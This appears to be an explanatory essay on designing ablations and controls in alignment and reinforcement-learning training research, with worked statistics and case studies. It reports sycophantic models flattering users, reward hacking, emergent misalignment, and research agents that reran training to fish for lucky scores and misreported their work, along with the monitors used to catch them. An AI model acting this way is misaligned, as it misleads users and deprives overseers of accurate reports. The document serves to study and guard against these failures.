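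Medical researchers face the same problem with surgery and use sham operations as a control. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) explains that a sham resembles the real procedure but omits the part that supposedly makes it work, so researchers must define that part first. In trials of a treatment for irregular heartbeat, both groups may also receive drugs, electric shocks to restore the rhythm, and close monitoring, so the trial measures what the treatment adds to that care. A third group that receives ordinary care helps separate the effect of the critical part from the effect of the whole procedure.

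An alignment study can use the same three arms, with an untreated baseline, a placebo version and the full method. If they score 60, 66 and 70, the procedure accounts for 6 points and the content for 4. Reporting only the comparison with the baseline would credit the content with all 10. Unlike a patient, a model doesn't change without treatment, so the checkpoint from before training can serve as the baseline, provided the researchers evaluate it in the same way as the other two arms.

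Kirouane and Petrocheilos used two placebos: randomly chosen training examples and random rewards. A model trained on 15,607 examples they had selected for the quality of their reasoning scored 69.5, and one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 69.0, so the selection made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers reduced the share of answers without the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards had no clear effect. Random rewards had greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B in mathematics, so researchers can't assume that a placebo will do nothing.

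The smallest possible replacement gives the clearest result. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) investigates why models keep using a familiar way of marking their final answer when the user asks for another. In one experiment, the researchers trained two models on SFT answers that were identical except for the final-answer marker. Any systematic difference between the two models must come from the marker.

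A placebo can also harm the model, as the control add-ons in the experiment with Claude's constitution may have done. Comparing the placebo arm with the untreated model shows whether this has happened.

### Match the budgets

A matched budget means that both arms get the same data, tokens, model calls or compute. Researchers usually can't match all of these. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses more compute per prompt than SFT. The practical solution is to match the budget that the claim concerns and report the others. Sengupta kept the number of parameters that process each token roughly equal, but the version with expert subnetworks had about three times as many parameters in total, so its large gain may come partly from extra capacity.

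The size of the budget matters even when both arms get the same amount. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, distinguish between components that speed up learning and those that raise the level a model finally reaches. They describe the pass rate R after an amount of compute C with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

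where R₀ is the starting pass rate and A the final level. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

For example, two hypothetical methods might both start at 20% and have B = 1. The first approaches 55% and makes half of that gain in 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second approaches 65% but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to make half of its gain.

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 |
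|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, lower final level | 37.5% | 50.0% | 52.9% |
| Slow method, higher final level | 31.3% | 50.0% | 57.9% |

The first method is ahead at 1,000 hours but behind the second at 16,000. Khatri and colleagues saw this with batch size, where small batches could look better early in training but large ones overtook them.

The ScaleRL study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of them on an 8B model that learned to solve math problems. The researchers first changed one part of a GRPO-like baseline at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, and combined the best choices into the ScaleRL recipe. They then ran leave-one-out tests of 16,000 GPU-hours each, returning one part of the recipe to its baseline version in each test. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 hours closely predicted the rest of these runs.

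The two designs gave very different results for the same components. Higher numerical precision in the model's final layer reduces mismatches between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Adding it to the baseline raised the estimated final level from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from ScaleRL made little difference. Replacing the baseline's loss with one called CISPO also greatly raised the final level. When the team put the old loss back into ScaleRL, the final level was about the same, but the model learned more slowly (B fell from 2.01 to 1.77).

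Khatri and colleagues kept both components, arguing that a part that looks redundant in one setting can provide stability in another. They had direct evidence for the precision change, which did help on a larger model. Their leave-one-out tests suggest that most of the components speed up learning without changing the final level much. Three runs of the full recipe gave an error margin of 0.02 for the final level, so the tests could have missed smaller differences.

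The results on speed also depend on how the team fitted the curves. To compare the values of B, the team fixed A at its average across all the runs and fitted the curves again, so any real difference in the final level would show up as a difference in speed. For runs that stop before the curve flattens, the final level is itself an extrapolation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most research budgets. In its experiments, a curve with no upper limit fitted the observed range about as well as the one with a plateau. For short runs, a claim about speed is therefore safer than a claim about the final level.

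### Tune the baseline as hard as the method

Each arm needs its own search for good settings, with the same number of attempts, because giving every arm identical settings can be unfair. In Sengupta's preliminary tests, the best learning rate for one optimizer was eight times the best rate for the other, so a shared rate would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) follows this rule for alignment, searching extensively for good PPO, GRPO and DPO settings and using five seeds to check that the results are stable.

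The study also has to run the baseline and the method through the same evaluation script, as the low starting scores in the random-reward studies showed. Even a shared script can favor one side, so a result from a single setting can mislead. Verma reports that a trained 14B model beat its starting model by 16.7 points when both always chose their most likely next word, and lost to it by 23.6 points when both reasoned at length first.

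### Repeat the training and size the evaluation

Scores vary for two reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Evaluating the same model again gives a different score because its answers are sampled at random and the test has a limited number of questions. Training again with a new random seed produces a different model, which can also change the score.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the first kind of variation by evaluating nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the seed that determines the sampled answers. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 percentage points each, scores varied by up to 15 points. One model's average also differed by up to 8 points depending on the hardware of the computing cluster. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for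 small tests.

They then evaluated published models, using the same procedure for each, with ten seeds for the AIME tests. The table shows AIME 2024 results for a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and four models that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 |
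| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the only model trained from this starting point that improved robustly across the tests. Using ten evaluation seeds reduces the effect of randomness in the answers, but the test still has only 30 questions. Because the study used one finished model per method, it can't show how much a second training run would have differed.

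Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured variation between training runs by training a Qwen model three times with the same data and settings. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured by comparing different data and recipes, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The language of the model's reasoning hardly varied between the three runs, so a study that is too small for one outcome may be large enough for another.

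The number of training runs needed per arm follows from the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the smallest gain worth detecting, Δ:

n ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (80% power). Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Verma's runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point gain would take 16 runs per arm, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99.

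Other experiments are much less noisy. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7B model and at most 0.5 for a 32B model. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports about 0.3 points for an average over 14 benchmarks, and three runs per arm were enough to establish a gain of 3.2 points. But safety measures can be noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a small Llama model whose harmfulness score after the same fine-tuning could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

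Researchers therefore have to estimate σ for their own setup by repeating at least one configuration before they start the ablations. A few repeats give only a rough estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

Rare failures, which matter most for safety, require large evaluations. To distinguish failure rates p₁ and p₂ with the same error risks, each arm needs about

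n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials.

| Failure rates to distinguish | Trials per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The third row applies to one of Anthropic's ablations of its advice data, in which omitting a step was associated with a misalignment rate of 2% instead of about 1%. With 2,300 trials per arm, we would expect 23 failures with the step and 46 without it. With 200 trials per arm, we would expect 2 and 4, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

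Responses to the same prompt aren't fully independent, so a study that samples more than one per prompt needs more responses in total. With eight responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, the study needs about 10,400 responses to 1,300 prompts instead of the 2,300 trials.

These numbers also assume that there is no variation between training runs. If r runs each go through m independent trials, the variance of the average failure rate p is approximately

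σ² / r + p(1 − p) / (r m)

Testing each model on more trials reduces sampling error, but not the variation between training runs. If the true failure rate varied between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, distinguishing 1% from 2% would take about four training runs per arm, even with unlimited trials. A large evaluation of one model per arm can show that the two models differ, but it can't show that the difference comes from the methods.

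### Use several base models and finish on a fresh test

A component's effect can depend on the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most reinforcement learning methods did little for the distilled R1 models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three such methods raised the MATH-500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, though the official instruction-tuned version scored higher, at 82.9%. Testing only one of these starting points would have given the wrong impression of the other. It makes sense to include at least two model families, and both a base model and one that has already been through alignment training. It also makes sense to report results separately for each model, because an average can hide a gain on one and a loss on another.

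The last step is to evaluate the method on a held-out test. Krishnamachari warns that if researchers tune every setting on the test that produces the headline result, the result measures the tuning. The LIMR method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, but on AIME 2025 the score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such differences to overfitting. Qwen had probably also seen some of the older questions in pretraining. A new test protects against both problems.

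The study of agents that configure scientific simulators shows how to divide a small set of tasks. It used 18 of its 46 tasks for development and 17 for choosing between versions, kept 10 for the final test, and dropped one.

### A checklist for readers of a paper

- Does the paper list all the differences between the method and the baseline, including data sources, compute and software?
- Is there a run for the specific claim, or only a comparison of the full method with the baseline?
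- Do the component results come from removal, addition or both, and what do they sum to compared with the total gain?
- When the researchers removed a component, did they put something of equal length, format and cost in its place?
- Did both arms get the same budget, and would a longer run change the ranking?
- How many settings did the researchers try for the baseline, and how many for the method?
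- Do the error bars cover repeated training, or only repeated evaluation of one model?
- Is the evaluation large enough to detect the difference the paper reports?
- Does the result hold for more than one model family and on a test that had no role in development?

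## The costs of skipping decomposition and of doing it

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that combined several changes to the model's training. Four days later the company started withdrawing it because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers test many small adjustments separately, combine the promising ones into a single model, and evaluate that model before launch. The candidates in this update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

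### How harmless changes can add up

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behavior. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

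Testing each change alone could miss this. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the total by 0.4 points toward flattery.

| Changes included | Lead of the honest answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Any one | 0.6 |
| Any two | 0.2 |
| All three | −0.2 |

Training still favors the honest answer with any one or two of the three changes, but it favors the flattering answer when all three are made. The shifts in reward add up, but the model's behavior can change abruptly because training pushes it toward whichever answer scores higher.

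OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no ablation, so the real update may have worked differently. One change could have caused most of the damage alone, and the separate tests could have missed it for the same reason the final tests did.

OpenAI did test the combination. The offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. The user trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are close to the feedback used in the new reward signal. If users' ratings favor agreeable answers, a model trained on those ratings will tend to do well in such a trial. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

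Testing each part separately therefore can't replace testing the combination, and testing the combination helps only if the evaluations measure the right thing. OpenAI would probably have approved the update even with a full factorial design, given the evaluations it had at the time.

### The same training on different starting models

A change can also be safe for one model and harmful for another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies methods that train a model to give similar outputs across repeated samples or different versions of a prompt. The model generates its own training data, so these methods need few or no human labels. Developers often assume that the methods don't affect alignment.

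To test this, the researchers fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways. For sycophancy, they used conversations in which a user correctly states the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. A model counted as sycophantic if it later confirmed wrong answers too. They then applied seven consistency methods, in 602 runs altogether, and measured how the misbehavior changed.

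Five of the methods have the model generate new training examples. These methods reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs. They reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice leads to broad misbehavior, in 72%. They reduced sycophancy in only 25% and usually increased it. A developer who measured only reward hacking would have approved training that often made the model more sycophantic.

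The effect on sycophancy depended heavily on the starting model.

| Llama 3.1 version | Average change in sycophancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Base | +19.8 |
| Instruct | −0.2 |

This is a 20-point interaction between consistency training and whatever Meta did to turn the base models into the Instruct versions. A team that tested the method only on Instruct models would conclude it was harmless, and another team might then apply it to a base model before any alignment training. Africa and Mani warn that custom training pipelines increasingly start from base models.

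The claim that RLHF provides the protection rests on a comparison that can't isolate RLHF's effect. The Instruct models went through Meta's whole alignment process, including supervised training, so any part of that process could be responsible. Separating the effects of each part would require applying consistency training to checkpoints from each stage.

The starting model may also explain why earlier studies found that two of these methods reduced sycophancy. Those studies used ordinary aligned models, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly not sycophantic. Africa and Mani started from models that had already learned to agree with users, and training on those models' own answers could reinforce their sycophancy.

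### Paying for parts that add nothing

Some consistency methods generate several answers to each prompt, score them and train on the best one. Africa and Mani varied the number of answers from 1 to 16 in the reward-hacking experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. A single answer, which leaves nothing to select, gave the best or nearly the best results, reducing the misbehavior by 22 points under one scoring method and 17 under another. Generating 16 answers takes roughly 16 times as much computing as generating one, and it did not reliably improve the results on this test.

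A stronger model wasn't a better source of training examples either. Replacing up to half of the generated examples with answers from the original 8B Instruct model reduced reward hacking further. Using answers from the stronger 70B Instruct model, which costs more to run, gave a smaller benefit.

An unnecessary part of a method wastes the most compute when it runs on every query, as extra rounds of multi-agent debate do. An unnecessary training stage uses extra compute only once per model.

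### Research aimed at the wrong part

Africa and Mani show why researchers can waste effort improving a scoring rule that seems to explain a method's success. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. Choosing the highest-scoring answer increases misalignment if η rises with s and reduces it if η falls. If η is flat, the choice does not affect misalignment, however many answers the model generates.

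In most of their experiments, η was nearly flat. For one method applied to the 70B Instruct model, the share of misaligned answers stayed between 47% and 56% across all tenths of the score range. Always choosing from the best tenth would therefore have reduced misalignment by less than 9 points from the average, and a better way of choosing the highest score could hardly improve on that.

The researchers also trained a control model on one of its own answers per prompt, without scoring or selection. This alone reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8. They conclude that most of the reduction in both comes from training on self-generated text, which shifts the model's overall style of response. Studying that shift would be a better use of time than designing another scoring rule.

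Sycophancy needs a different explanation, since the control lowered it by 0.7 points while the full methods tended to raise it. Africa and Mani attribute the increase to selection and scoring. But self-refinement, in which the model writes a draft and then improves it, raised sycophancy by 7.8 points without selecting among answers. Rewriting and selection may both contribute, and a researcher trying to prevent sycophancy would need to test them separately.

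### Safety claims that rest on the wrong cause

A claim that a model is safe can also rest on several reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low, based on claims about what the models can do covertly, how likely they are to be misaligned, and how well safeguards would limit the damage.

In October, the independent evaluator METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

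A simple model shows why the reason matters. The risk of catastrophe is roughly

P(misaligned) × P(capable of the harm, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

The figures below are invented.

| | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Model B | 0.2% | 100% | 50% | 0.1% |

Both models are equally risky today. If a successor to model A is certain to be capable of the harm and nothing else changes, its risk is 5%, 50 times model A's. Model B's low risk doesn't depend on limited capability, so a more capable successor would be no riskier if it were equally well aligned. A company that credited alignment training for model A's safety might deploy the successor with the same training and expect the same low risk.

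Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. The limitations it lists for its argument include the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. METR also cited limited capabilities a year earlier when it agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low. Capabilities have grown a great deal since then, so this reason needs rechecking with every new model.

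The October review is an expert judgment and includes no experiment that separates the causes. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Based on examples in the internal version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

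### When skipping is reasonable

Decomposing a large training run can take more compute than the run itself. Each leave-one-out test for ScaleRL used 16,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 32 runs in a full factorial study of five components would take 512,000 GPU-hours, more than the entire ScaleRL project used.

Developers can run the ablations on smaller models, but the results may not transfer. In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training usually reduced reward hacking in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion, it made reward hacking worse and eliminated emergent misalignment. The researchers call these results exploratory because they ran only one seed per configuration at that size. The reversal could therefore be noise, but a developer about to train a 70B model can't safely assume so.

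Sometimes a problem has to be fixed before anyone knows which change caused it. OpenAI monitored the GPT-4o update for two days, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. It removed every change, including any that were useful, but waiting for ablations would have left people talking to the sycophantic model, and the company could investigate afterward. The same reasoning can apply to a new method that fixes a serious problem and passes broad safety tests, since users benefit even if nobody knows which part of the method is responsible.

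Whether to test for a surplus component depends partly on how much compute the test is likely to save. Suppose an ablation takes 16,000 GPU-hours, the component uses 1,000 GPU-hours in each future training run, and the ablation has a one-in-four chance of showing that the component is unnecessary. The expected saving is 250 GPU-hours per run, so recovering the compute used by the ablation would take 64 runs. Few developers would train the same recipe that often. If the component instead slows every answer to millions of users, the savings may quickly outweigh the compute used by the test.

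This calculation leaves out the value of knowing why a model is safe. A developer who plans to keep a costly component anyway may still need the ablation before claiming that the component will protect the next model.

### What automated researchers can make cheaper

Ablations require researchers' time, among other resources, and AI agents are starting to do some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system in which five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on one alignment failure, such as deception or sycophancy. After other agents have reviewed the literature, each of the five proposes a training method, writes the code, trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sends the model to a separate evaluator. The agents share their results and continue for up to 48 hours.

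For each safety benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The evaluator takes the geometric mean of a method's improvement over three to five benchmarks. If a method achieves half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the mean is zero, so the agents can't succeed by improving some measures and ignoring another. The evaluator also rejects methods that significantly worsen performance on general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

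The best methods improved results on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures studied, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging for small-scale research, but it shows only that whole methods transferred. Each part's contribution could still have changed with model size.

An agent cost about $4 per hour in model usage, compared with $150 per hour for a human researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher working the maximum of eight hours ($1,200). These figures don't include the GPUs. The 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and on each failure the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents'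 score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

They also tested whether human ideas made the agents more effective. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so having an expert choose the direction made no measurable difference in this setting. The agents had read the same published research in every run, so human work still contributed to the runs in which they chose their own direction.

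The researchers then took their own system apart by removing one component at a time from a run on sycophancy.

| Removed component | Possible improvement achieved, with → without |
|---|---|
| Shared forum for results | 23.3% → 17.1% |
| Literature review | 29.4% → 20.7% |
| Internet access | no detectable loss |

Chen and colleagues call these results suggestive because they ran each condition only once. The intact system's scores also differ by 6.1 points between the first two comparisons, almost exactly the apparent effect of the forum. If that difference is ordinary variation between runs, the forum may contribute little.

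Automated search can also create new bundled methods faster than people can take them apart. The agents' methods grew more complex over a run, and complex methods tended to score higher, but later methods had also benefited from more trial and error. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed, so many additions were probably unnecessary. The agents had little reason to remove them because the score didn't reward simplicity.

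In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the checkpoint had already been through supervised training that included alignment data, so the whole score can't be attributed to those examples. Sonnet had also used that audit to select its best version, which probably inflated the 65%.

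Using an AI agent to run the study saves the most when training runs are short. A full factorial study of three components with five seeds takes 40 runs, or 20 GPU-hours if each run lasts 30 minutes on one GPU. An agent could write the code and manage the runs for a few dollars an hour. When one run takes 16,000 GPU-hours, cheaper labor hardly changes the total cost.

### When the automated write-up is wrong

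Cheap experiments are useful only if the reports on them are trustworthy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training significantly. The 35% fell to 15% when the evaluators compared scores after similar training time and counted only the part of the method that fell within the rules. Fable's technique produced no real improvement.

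Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did little. A newer model, Fable 5.1, presented one change as its main innovation although it contributed little to the score. A reader who trusted these accounts would credit the wrong component, much as readers of human papers have done.

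Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of an agent's research carefully, which reduces the savings. They also note that progress has been very fast, with recent models scoring far better than models would have a year earlier. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes from two case studies that agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify but can't yet do open-ended research. A planned ablation belongs mostly to the first category, because a person can specify the runs and the measure in advance.

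Chen and colleagues used several safeguards of this kind. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it couldn't change the text after seeing the results. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the paper matched the code. A later review of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. None of the methods that the researchers reported as best involved cheating.

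Committing to an explanation in advance stops an agent from inventing one to fit the result, but the explanation can still be wrong. An agent may sincerely credit a new loss function for a gain that came from the data, and only an ablation would reveal the mistake.
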